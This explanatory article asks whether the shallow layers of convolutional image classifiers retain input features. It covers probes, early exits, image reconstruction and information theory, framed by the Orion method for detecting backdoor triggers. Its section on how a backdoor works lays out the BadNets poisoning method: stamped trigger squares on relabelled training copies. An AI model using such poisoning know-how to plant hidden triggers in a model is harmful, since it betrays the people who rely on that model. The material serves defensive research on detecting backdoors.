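# Do the shallow layers of a deep network retain the input's original features? Layer-by-layer accuracy, early exits and images that carry a trigger

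## What it means for a layer to retain features

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives one score per class. Researchers call the layers near the input shallow and those near the output deep. A user normally gets only the final label. To find out what the layers in between contain, researchers attach small classifiers to them, rebuild images from their outputs, or measure how far apart those outputs are for different images.

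The question matters in computer security. An attacker who controls a network's training can plant a backdoor, which makes the network give a label of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in an image. *Orion* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to detect such images, based partly on the claim that "the shallow network still retains the original features of backdoor samples", meaning images with the trigger added. If the claim holds, the early layers preserve the real content of a tampered image, and a defender may be able to recover it. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on what "retains" means.

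### How a convolutional classifier works

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a block of weights that spans all the incoming grids and covers a small patch of each, often 3 × 3 positions. The layer places a filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and stores the sum of the products plus a constant. It then shifts the filter by one position and repeats the calculation. The resulting grid is that filter's feature map. For example, a filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right produces large numbers wherever a dark area borders a bright one to its right.

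A nonlinear step follows the convolution, usually the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without it, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Pooling layers then shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block.

The VGG networks, described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), follow this design closely, and several of the backdoor experiments use them. The original version takes a 224 × 224 image, and its standard 16-layer form, VGG-16, uses only 3 × 3 filters. The first layer produces 64 feature maps, and the number of maps doubles after each pooling step until it reaches 512. Five pooling steps reduce the width and height of the maps from 224 to 7. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output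 depends on every input. The last layer computes 1,000 scores, one per class, which the softmax function converts to probabilities.

That last layer is a linear classifier, which computes each score as a weighted sum of the incoming numbers plus a constant. The layers before it transform the image into a form that weighted sums can classify well enough. The image contains about 150,000 numbers, the first layer outputs about 3.2 million, and the maps that reach the fully connected layers contain about 25,000. So the shallow layers have ample room to hold the whole image, and the deep ones have much less.

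A single number in a feature map (a unit) depends on only part of the image. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define this region as the unit's receptive field; pixels outside it have no effect on the unit whatever. One 3 × 3 layer gives a field of 3 × 3 pixels, two in a row give 5 × 5, three give 7 × 7. Pooling speeds up the growth, because one step on a shrunken map covers several pixels of the original. For networks with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the field as

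r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1)

where the sum runs over the layers l, k_l is the width of the filter in layer l and s_l is its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. For VGG-16 the formula gives 5 pixels after two convolutions, 14 after four, 40 after seven and 212 after the last pooling step.

Luo and colleagues showed that a pixel's influence on a unit falls off from the centre of the unit's receptive field, roughly following a bell curve. In a plain stack of n convolutional layers, the region with real influence grows only with the square root of n, while the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to n. A shallow unit can therefore respond to an edge or a patch of colour, but it can hardly respond to a whole object such as a dog.

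### Attaching a classifier to a hidden layer

To measure what a hidden layer offers, one can take its output for many images and fit a classifier to it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the simplest useful kind. If h is the list of numbers that the layer produces, their linear probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

and training adjusts only the weights W and the constants b, so as to predict the correct labels. The main network, or backbone, stays frozen: Alain and Bengio block the correction signal that would otherwise flow from the probe back into it. They compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading without (one hopes) changing the temperature. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no local minima for the training to get stuck in. The accuracy of the probe then indicates the linear separability of the layer's features,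 meaning how well weighted sums can tell the classes apart.

Shallow layers are hard to probe in practice because they are so large. In Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, the first few layers produce a few million numbers each, and a probe on one of them would take up gigabytes. With that many weights, the probe could also memorise its training images, which would make its score meaningless. Alain and Bengio avoided these problems by pooling each feature map or using a random subset of the numbers. A probe on a shallow layer therefore often reads a reduced copy of the layer, and a poor score may partly reflect information lost in the reduction.

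An internal classifier is much the same device, but the network can stop there and use the classifier's label as its answer, which is called an early exit. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) shrink every feature map larger than 4 × 4 to that size, using a learned mixture of maximum and average pooling, and feed the result to one fully connected layer. They kept the design simple so that the classifier would do little processing of its own. They attach six of these classifiers, at about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent of the network's total computation. Huang and colleagues adopted nearly the same design for Orion under the name "side nets".

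How to interpret an internal classifier depends most on whether the backbone could change while the classifier trained. Kaya and colleagues test two versions. In one, they freeze a finished network and train only the attached classifiers, so the network's own predictions don't change. In the other, they train everything together from scratch. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then the final classifier's loss plus a weighted loss for each internal classifier. The weights start at 0.01 and rise to each classifier's share of the total computation. This directly trains the shallow layers to make the classes easy to tell apart, which ordinary training never does, so good accuracy at a shallow exit of such a network is evidence only about networks trained this way.

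The same two approaches appear in work on language networks, where *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) calls them separate and joint training. On one text-classification task with the language network BERT, *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (2024) reports 68.5 percent accuracy for a frozen backbone and 84.2 percent for joint training at the smallest computing budget. At the largest budget, the frozen backbone was slightly ahead, 85.7 percent to 84.4. So the frozen version is the relevant one for the question of what an ordinary network keeps in its shallow layers, and both Orion and the backdoor experiment of Kaya and colleagues use it.

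### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

Attached classifiers usually do better the deeper they sit. This looks odd next to a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. If Z is computed from Y alone, and Y in turn from X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

In a network, each layer works only on the output of the one before. It follows that

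I(class; layer 2) ≤ I(class; layer 1) ≤ I(class; image)

and so on up to the output. No layer can add information about the class. Alain and Bengio, who started from this puzzle, put it in terms of a photograph that may or may not show a lion: the image holds at most one bit on that matter, and no amount of processing produces a second. Yet a linear probe finds the lion more reliably in the deep layers.

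A toy example shows how both can be true. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Class A contains the images whose two numbers agree, and class B contains those whose numbers differ. No straight line separates the classes. A line would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b such that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive for both A images and negative for both B images. Adding the two A conditions gives 2b > 0, and adding the two B conditions gives 2b < 0, so b would have to be both positive and negative. A line can classify at most three of the four images correctly.

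Now apply one layer with two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

| Image (x₁, x₂) | Class | Layer output (h₁, h₂) | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | A | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (1, −1) | B | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | B | (0, 0) | 0 |

The rule "A if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1" gets all four images right, so the class is easier to read after the layer than before it. The layer keeps the one bit of information about the class but reduces the information about the image as a whole from 2 bits to 1.5, because the two B images now give the same output.

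Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, for example all linear classifiers. H_V(Y|X) is then the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach when it guesses Y from X, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the same thing without access to X, and the usable information is the difference:

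I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, it is close to what a linear probe measures. In the toy case, the information usable by a linear predictor rises from 0 bits to 1. It starts at 0 even though a line can classify three of the four images correctly, because the penalty on the fourth outweighs the gain on the others. Xu and colleagues give encryption as a starker example. An encrypted message holds all the information in the plain text, but a reader without the computing power to break the cipher can extract practically none of it.

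Some papers describe usable information as violating the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says it does not, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The two descriptions agree in substance, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and usable information is a different quantity.

The inequality implies that any information about the class in a deep layer must also be present, in some form, in every earlier layer. A classifier that fails at a shallow layer therefore does not prove that the information is missing there, since it may be in a form that the classifier cannot use.

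### How a backdoor works

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the standard method of planting a backdoor. For example, an attacker might target a network that will be trained to sort photographs into ten classes, including cats and dogs. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a small white square to the bottom right corner of each copy, labels every copy "dog", and puts the copies in the training set. Each cat photograph the attacker copied is now in the set twice, labelled "cat" without the square and "dog" with it. Because the two versions differ only in the square, training pushes the network to label images with the square "dog", whatever else they show.

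A cat photograph with the square is a triggered image, whose true class is "cat" and whose target class is "dog". The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class. A backdoored network behaves normally on clean data, meaning correctly labelled images without a trigger, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. In their 2017 experiments with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues planted 90 backdoors that used a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor.

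Receptive fields limit how much such a trigger can change in the early layers. Suppose the square is 5 × 5 pixels and sits in the corner of a 32 × 32 image. After two 3 × 3 convolutions, each unit depends on a 5 × 5 patch, so the square can affect 49 of the 1,024 positions in a feature map. The values at the other 975 are exactly what they would be without it. The square can alter every unit only in layers whose receptive fields are much wider than the image. For small patches like this one, the geometry of the network therefore guarantees a fair amount of retention in the first layers, however the network is trained. This guarantee does not extend to triggers that spread over the whole image, some of which Huang and colleagues also tested.

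### Four senses of "retain"

The word can mean at least four things, and different experiments measure them.

A layer may retain the image in the sense that someone could rebuild it from the layer's output. Reconstruction experiments test this. In one form that Alain and Bengio describe, the experimenter searches for an image that would produce the same output at that layer, favoring images that look smooth. The layer probably discarded any details missing from the result, though the search can also miss details that the layer kept.

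Retaining features can also mean that a simple classifier can read the class from the layer. Linear probes and internal classifiers measure this. For triggered images, the usual test is to train the classifier on clean data and check whether it still outputs the true class when the trigger is present. The class can be easier to read from a layer where the image is harder to rebuild, as in the toy case. Raw pixels are the extreme example, since they preserve the image perfectly but are a poor input for a linear classifier.

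A layer may also retain features in the sense that its output for a triggered cat stays close to its outputs for ordinary cats. Distance measures test this, and their results can differ from a classifier's on the same layer. Suppose a layer has two units, and clean cats give (1, 0) while clean dogs give (−1, 10). A triggered cat that gives (1, 10) is at distance 10 from the cats and only 2 from the dogs, but a classifier that uses only the first number still labels it a cat.

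In the last sense, a layer retains features only if the network's final answer depends on them. Finding a feature in a layer does not establish this. Gu and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with two networks side by side, one that classifies the object and one that detects the trigger, plus a merging layer that overrides the classifier whenever the detector finds the trigger. A real attacker has to fit both functions into a single network, but in this illustration the true class of a triggered image would be readable all the way to the merging layer, even though the answer would not depend on it. To test for this dependence, an experimenter has to alter the features or the way the network was trained and see whether the answer changes.

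Huang and colleagues do not say which of these they mean. Their sentence about retention follows a set of heat maps showing which parts of an image weigh most in the classification at each depth. They then use that sentence to justify recovering the original label from the shallow internal classifiers. Label recovery needs only readability, so it would work just as well if the image could not be rebuilt, or if the final answer did not depend on the features that the shallow classifiers use.

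## Rebuilding the image from hidden layers

Researchers rebuild an image from a layer's output either by searching for an image that produces the same output at that layer or by training a second network, called a decoder, to turn the layer's outputs into images. With either method, the shallow layers of ordinary classifiers give near-photographic copies and the deep layers give much vaguer ones. The two methods lead to different conclusions about what the deep layers have lost.

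### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treat the search as a minimisation problem. Let Φ be the part of the network up to the chosen layer, and x₀ the original image. They look for the image x with the lowest value of

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λ R(x)

The first term measures how far the layer's output for x is from its output for the original image. R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets its weight. One part of the penalty grows steeply when pixel values leave their normal range. The other adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images. The search starts from random noise, and the network's weights stay fixed throughout. At each step, gradient descent computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the total, then shifts all the pixels to lower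 it.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this in 2014 to a copy of AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They describe the first few layers as "essentially an invertible code of the image". Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers looked like photographs, but became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers were arrangements of parts similar, but not identical, to those in the original. For example, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes.

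The reported errors are differences between the layer's outputs, not between pixels, as a percentage of the typical distance between the outputs for two different photographs. Averaged over 100 images, the error was 10.0 percent at the first convolution and 8.5 percent at the last layer, although the last layer gave some of the least faithful pictures. The last layer has only 1,000 numbers, and a great many images produce nearly the same ones, so a match is easy to find. With a much weaker penalty, the error at the last layer fell to 5.3 percent, but the resulting images barely looked like photographs.

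Feather and colleagues tested in 2023 whether people recognise such matched images. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), they used more than a dozen image classifiers and asked people to sort the images into 16 classes. People could make some sense of images matched to early layers, but images matched to deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them with close to chance accuracy.

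### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each AlexNet layer they studied. If φ is the layer's output for an image x, the decoder produces a picture f(φ), and training minimises the average squared pixel error, ‖x − f(φ)‖². The best possible decoder under this rule outputs

f(φ) = E[x | φ]

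which is the average of all natural images that would give the output φ, weighted by how common they are. Blur therefore shows where the layer's output leaves the picture open. If φ fits a bird at ten different positions, the decoder returns a smear across all ten.

In these 2015 experiments, pictures rebuilt from the convolutional layers were close to the original but lost fine detail with depth. Quality dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer, where the pixel error was about twice that of the last convolutional layer. Even pictures rebuilt from the 1,000 final scores kept the colour and rough position of large objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the same depths were sharper, but had the wrong colours and positions.

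The likely reason is that the two methods minimise different errors. If a change of colour alters the deep layers' outputs only slightly, a search that stops at an approximate match can end on the wrong colour. A decoder trained to minimise pixel errors learns to use even small differences in the output that correlate with colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox also recoloured a photograph of a red apple green or blue, and could recover the colour precisely from the final scores. The usual colours of apples could not explain a blue reconstruction, so the information must have been in the scores. Most of it lay in the small scores of classes outside the top five, so an image's predicted label is a poor guide to what even the last layer contains.

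Dosovitskiy and Brox then trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's to reconstruct the images. Reconstructions from the last convolutional layer became almost perfect, even though that layer outputs only 9,216 numbers for an image of about 155,000. Most of the detail lost at that depth was therefore due to AlexNet's training as a classifier rather than the layer's size. A shallow layer can also lose detail because of its design. Reconstructions from the first layer stayed fairly poor even after the joint training, which Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute to its filters moving four pixels at a time and to the pooling that follows.

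### Detail supplied by the decoder

A decoder learns about images in general as well as about the layer it inverts, and its pictures reflect both. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG, a hand-designed description of an image that records the directions of edges. They computed it from greyscale copies, so it contained no colour. Their decoder still produced colour pictures, often with the correct blues for sky and sea and greens for grass and trees, though in other cases it left areas grey or gave them the wrong colour. Someone who judged HOG by these pictures would wrongly conclude that it stores colour.

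Later decoders use much more of this general knowledge. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the blur of the 2015 pictures to averaging over all possible reconstructions, and aims for sharper ones. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) describes the remedy as also training the decoder to fool a second network that distinguishes reconstructions from real photographs. Such a decoder must choose one plausible version of each detail, even if the layer's output doesn't determine it. *FeatInv* (2025) feeds a classifier's last feature map to Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, together with the text prompt "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image". A generator like this can draw convincing feathers even if the layer's output records only that the image shows a bird facing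 left.

So a good reconstruction overstates what a layer holds whenever the decoder could have guessed the detail. A reconstruction can also understate what a layer holds if the method fails to recover detail that is there. *PEEL the Layers and Find Yourself* (2025) studies ResNet-18, a residual network, in which each block adds its result to its input. The older search by optimisation fails on this network's deeper layers, but the paper's new method recovers the image well from them, at least in the example with random weights.

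### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) returned to the search method, which avoids learned knowledge of photographs. Using 64 ImageNet images, they added random noise to a layer's output in VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and then rebuilt each image from the noisy output. In the lower layers, the rebuilt image still correlated at about 0.9 with the original even when the noisy output correlated at only 0.3 with the true output. The upper layers tolerated less noise. Onoo and colleagues explain these results mainly by redundancy, which fits the fact that VGG's first layer outputs about twenty times as many numbers as the image contains.

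Networks of other designs also lose pixel detail with depth. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports decoder results for vision transformers of the DINO family, which learn from images without labels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 30.19 decibels at layer 1 to 28.32 at layer 3 and 25.48 at layer 5, which means the typical pixel error rose from about 3 percent of the brightness range to about 5. A decoder with 415 million parameters, working from the final layer of another DINO network, reached only 18.09 decibels, an error of roughly 12 percent, and changed the colour of a hat.

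All these methods invert many layers at once, which makes it hard to tell where the loss occurs. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured one layer at a time in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. At each position, a layer turns one patch of its input into one number per feature map. They fitted a linear decoder that rebuilds the patch from those numbers, using 40,000 images, and tested it on 8,000 others. Their score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers:

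R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

In seven of the nine networks, including VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-50, R² was close to 1.0 at the first layer but only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last. (These figures leave out 1 × 1 filters.) In MobileNetV2, R² fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79.

Scores depended less on depth than on compression, which is the number of independent directions in which the patches vary divided by the number of feature maps the layer produces. Four layers of ResNet-50 with identical dimensions scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and their compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, respectively. The layer that compressed least had the highest score. Layers with at least as many feature maps as directions of variation scored close to 1 at any depth.

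Training had surprisingly little effect on how much of a layer's input could be recovered. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones, fed the layer the same patches and fitted a new decoder. The average difference in recovery between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a small ResNet, and in 10 of 13 networks the trained weights recovered slightly less. Much of the loss at a single layer therefore comes from its shape and from ReLU, whatever the network has learned.

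These scores don't directly measure how much of the picture survives. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a layer's full output holds more about each position than the single column of numbers the decoder receives. The score also depends on how varied the patches are. In VGG-16, the last layer scored 0.98 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.75 after training on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Random weights showed the same gap, so the difference came from the patches that reached the layer. The decoder can therefore recover a deep layer's input almost perfectly even when that input has already lost most of the image.

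### A classifier that keeps the whole image

Since the deep layers of ordinary classifiers lose so much, it is natural to suppose that a network has to discard most of the picture in order to classify it well. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, disproved this by building a classifier that discards nothing before its final step. Each block receives its input in two halves, a and b, and outputs

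(b, a + F(b))

where F is a stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To run the block backwards, one takes b from the first half of the output, computes F(b) again and subtracts it from the second half, which leaves a. F itself need not be invertible. For example, if a = 5, b = 3 and F squares its input, the output is (3, 14), and 14 − 3² gives back 5, although squaring alone can't be undone (3 and −3 have the same square).

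Ordinary networks also lose information when they shrink their feature maps. i-RevNet instead moves the four numbers in each 2 × 2 square into four separate maps, which halves the width and height but keeps every number. It averages each map over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes the 1,000 class scores only after the last block. Jacobsen and colleagues compared two versions of i-RevNet with ResNet-50 and RevNet, an earlier design that is only partly reversible. Accuracy here is the share of ImageNet test photographs whose top-scoring class was correct.

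| Network (2018 results) | Invertible up to the final projection | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 26 million | 75.3% |
| RevNet | no | 28 million | 74.8% |
| i-RevNet, widened | yes | 181 million | 75.3% |
| i-RevNet, same size as the image throughout | yes | 29 million | 73.3% |

The widened invertible network matched ResNet-50's accuracy but needed about seven times as many parameters. With a similar number of parameters, the invertible network was between one and two percentage points less accurate. Running this smaller version backwards reconstructed ImageNet photographs with a relative error of about three parts in a million, close to the computer's rounding error.

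The classes still became easier to separate with depth. Jacobsen and colleagues took the output of each block for 100 ImageNet classes, averaged it over positions, and fitted a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. Both improved gradually from block to block, much as they did in ResNet-50, and faster over the last three layers. i-RevNet keeps all the information about the image, so the improvement must have come from rearranging it. The toy network of the previous section merged two images when it made its two classes separable, but i-RevNet shows that classifying well does not require such merging.

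i-RevNet also shows why a failed search is weak evidence of loss. Near a typical photograph, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 independent directions in which the image can change account for 80 percent of the network's response. Changes in most other directions barely move the output. The information about them is still there, but in differences so small that Jacobsen and colleagues needed the exact inverse to recover it.

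An i-RevNet with a backdoor would preserve each triggered image in full, including both the object and the trigger, through every block, and could still output the target class. Its deep layers would retain the original features just as its shallow layers do, so being able to rebuild the image from a layer can't explain why the final label is right or wrong.

### Attributes that the label does not depend on

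Researchers can also test whether a network retains individual properties of an image that its task doesn't require. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects in every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to identify one of these attributes, froze the network, and fitted linear classifiers to predict all three from its upper layers. For comparison, they fitted the same classifiers to untrained networks with random weights.

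The untrained networks already retained much of the information about the images. Colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional stage of AlexNet, while shape was harder to read and texture hardest. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed a large letter. Linear classifiers identified either letter from the same stage with over 60 percent accuracy, compared with 4.3 percent by chance. Accuracy then fell through the fully connected layers, even without training.

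Training raised the accuracy for the attribute that the network was trained to report, unless it was already at its maximum. It lowered the accuracy for the other two, which remained above chance but declined from the last convolutional stage through the fully connected layers. Training therefore partly suppressed the attributes that the task did not require, in addition to a loss that also occurred with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen did not try to decode the attributes from AlexNet's early convolutional layers. By the data processing inequality, those layers must contain at least as much information about each attribute as the later layers, though a linear classifier might not be able to extract it.

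More recent work finds that fine distinctions survive in the deep layers. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (2026) fits classifiers for 200 bird species to the last four blocks of a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, the classifiers chose the right one in 93 to 97 percent of photographs at every block.

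Even a useful attribute can become less readable during training if an easier one also predicts the label. When colour and shape were perfectly correlated in the 2020 experiments, so that either was enough to predict the label, AlexNet came to represent colour almost perfectly, while shape became less readable than in the untrained network. In another test, which used strings of binary digits instead of images, a small network relied on an easy feature that was right 80 percent of the time over a harder one that was right 90 percent of the time. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) followed up with similar images and found further biases of this kind.

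A backdoor trigger is usually an easy feature, and it always predicts the target label in the attacker's modified copies, so training on those copies favours the trigger over the object. But the clean images in the same training set contain no trigger, and the network can classify them only from the objects they show. Training therefore probably suppresses the object's features less strongly in a backdoored network than it suppressed shape in Hermann and Lampinen's networks.

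## Linear classifiers fitted to each layer of a frozen network

The class may be hard to predict from a layer with a linear classifier, even if the layer retains enough information to reconstruct the whole image. The error of a linear classifier, or probe, fitted to each layer of a frozen network usually falls with depth. How steeply it falls depends on how researchers shrink the large outputs of the early layers, how the network was trained and how its layers connect. In some networks the error levels off halfway, and in a few it rises.

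### From the pixels to the last block

In 2016, Alain and Bengio applied their linear probe to a pretrained ResNet-50. They fitted one probe to the output of each of the network's 16 residual blocks to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each block outputs between about 100,000 and 400,000 numbers, so they pooled every feature map over its full height and width, leaving one number per map.

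| Probe position | Size of the output | Numbers left after pooling | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 224 × 224 × 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 28 × 28 × 256 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 3 | 28 × 28 × 256 | 256 | 0.88 |
| Block 7 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 14 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

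Random guessing would give an error of 0.999. The error fell from each block to the next, except between blocks 7 and 8, where it rose by 0.01. It fell to 0.77 over the first eight blocks and to 0.31 over the other eight, so most of the improvement came in the second half. Alain and Bengio found the regularity of the decline surprising, because ordinary training optimizes linear separability only at the last layer, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

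They got a similar curve from Inception v3 after two weeks of training, again almost without reversals. The by-product argument is a little weaker here because Inception v3 has an auxiliary classifier on a side branch, and its loss also trains the layers below it. Early in training, this classifier had a slightly lower error than the main one.

The third network was a small one for handwritten digits, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Alain and Bengio put probes before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step, and ran them once before training and once after. Before training, when all the weights were random, the error already fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across the layers, with most of the drop at the first ReLU. This makes sense because a convolution only computes weighted sums, which a linear probe can compute itself. The ReLU is the first step that gives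 the probe something it could not have computed. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, a theoretical paper from 2026, studies the same effect.

On an easy task like classifying digits, random layers can produce much of the fall in error from layer to layer, so the fall doesn't by itself show that training contributed anything. The only way to measure the random layers' share is to compare the trained network with an untrained copy.

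### How pooling and sampling handicap the early layers

In the ResNet-50 experiment, the deeper probes also received more numbers, from 256 at block 1 to 2,048 at block 16. If Alain and Bengio pooled the pixels by the same rule, as their description implies, the probe on the input received only the average red, green and blue of each photograph. In that case, we can infer very little about the pixels from its error of 0.99.

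Pooling also discards more useful information from a shallow layer than from a deep one. It averages 784 positions into one number in block 1, but only 49 in block 16. The average loses the position of each feature, and shallow features are of little use without it. For example, a printed 9 is a printed 6 turned upside down, so both contain about the same amount of vertical, horizontal and slanted edge. Averaged edge maps would hardly distinguish them, although the full maps would do so easily. A deep unit's receptive field covers most of the object, so its value already reflects how the parts fit together, and averaging does less harm. ResNet-50 also averages its last maps in this way before it computes the class scores, so training fits block 16, and no other block, to the same reduction that the probe uses.

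For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio sampled instead of pooling, and gave each probe 1,000 numbers picked at random from its layer's output. This was about a quarter of the roughly 4,000 numbers in the smallest layer and about one in 426 of the 426,320 in the largest. They concede that this favours some layers and that they found no simple fair solution, but note that conditions were roughly comparable for 13 of the 17 probes, whose layers each had more than 100,000 numbers.

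Both reductions make the early layers look worse than they are, which makes the curve steeper. The internal classifiers of Kaya and colleagues are less affected because they keep up to 16 numbers per map, which preserves roughly where each feature sits. The rise is not an artefact of these reductions, since the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, where the size of the output and the number of pooled values stayed the same.

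### Residual blocks that refine their input

Why should the error fall so evenly, if training cares only about the end? For residual networks there is a partial explanation. Each block adds its result to its input:

h_(j+1) = h_j + F_j(h_j)

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, ask what the loss would be if the final classifier worked directly on the features h_j, without the remaining blocks. Call this Loss(h_j), and let g_j be its gradient, the direction in feature space in which it grows fastest. If each F_j is small, a first-order expansion gives

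Loss(h_L) ≈ Loss(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · g_j

where h_L is the output of the last block and the sum runs over the blocks from i to the last. Training lowers the left side, and one way to do that is to make each product on the right negative. Suppose g_j is (2, −1) and the block adds (−0.1, 0.1). The product is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3, so the loss drops by about 0.3 at that block. Each block therefore has a reason to move the features a small step towards the right answer, even though nobody attached a classifier to it.

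In 2017, Jastrzębski and colleagues found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that the blocks added vectors that pointed against the gradient, most clearly in the later blocks. In a network of ten blocks that all had the same size, the first block added a vector up to twice as long as its input, while the later blocks made only small changes. When they removed the first block from this network after training, accuracy collapsed, but removing a single later block hardly changed it. A 110-layer ResNet, which has extra convolutions between its three stages, lost comparatively little accuracy whichever block they removed.

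They then placed the network's own final classifier after each block of the last stage. This is a harder test than a probe because they did not refit the classifier to the earlier features. Accuracy still rose very gradually from block to block. Much of the gain in the last five blocks came from borderline images, where a shift of less than 10 percent in probability would change whether the prediction was correct. The next block corrected a good share of these.

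The later blocks of such a network adjust their input but leave most of it in place, so features computed in the middle of the network have a fair chance of reaching the end, at least within a stage. The early blocks change their input so much that features from the first layers are unlikely to get that far.

### Equal steps and unequal ones

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, proposed something more exact, a formula for how much each layer contributes. Their measure compares the spread of images within a class to the spread between classes. Let x_ki be a layer's output for image i of class k, x̄_k the average for class k, which has n_k images, and x̄ the average over all n images. Then

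SS_b = (1/n) Σ_k n_k (x̄_k − x̄)(x̄_k − x̄)ᵀ

SS_w = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_i (x_ki − x̄_k)(x_ki − x̄_k)ᵀ

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. He and Su call D the separation fuzziness. With a single feature it is just one variance divided by another. If two equally large classes have averages of −1 and 1 and each has a variance of 0.5 around its own average, D is 0.5. A layer that keeps the averages but halves the variance brings D down to 0.25.

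The law says that every layer multiplies D by about the same factor:

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0

Here D_0 is the fuzziness of the raw pixels and ρ is between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and ended at roughly 2 percent of its starting value. Across nine such networks, the correlation between log D and layer number was −0.997 or stronger.

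The law describes the images the network trained on, and it appears only late in training, when the network fits them almost perfectly. In one 20-layer network it began to emerge after about 100 passes through the data. Before training, D can grow with depth, and early in training the shallow layers reduce it faster than the deep ones, which catch up later. The law holds for AlexNet and VGG networks, though less exactly than for fully connected ones. In residual networks it holds from block to block but not from layer to layer. He and Su did not find it in BERT or in networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's values during training.

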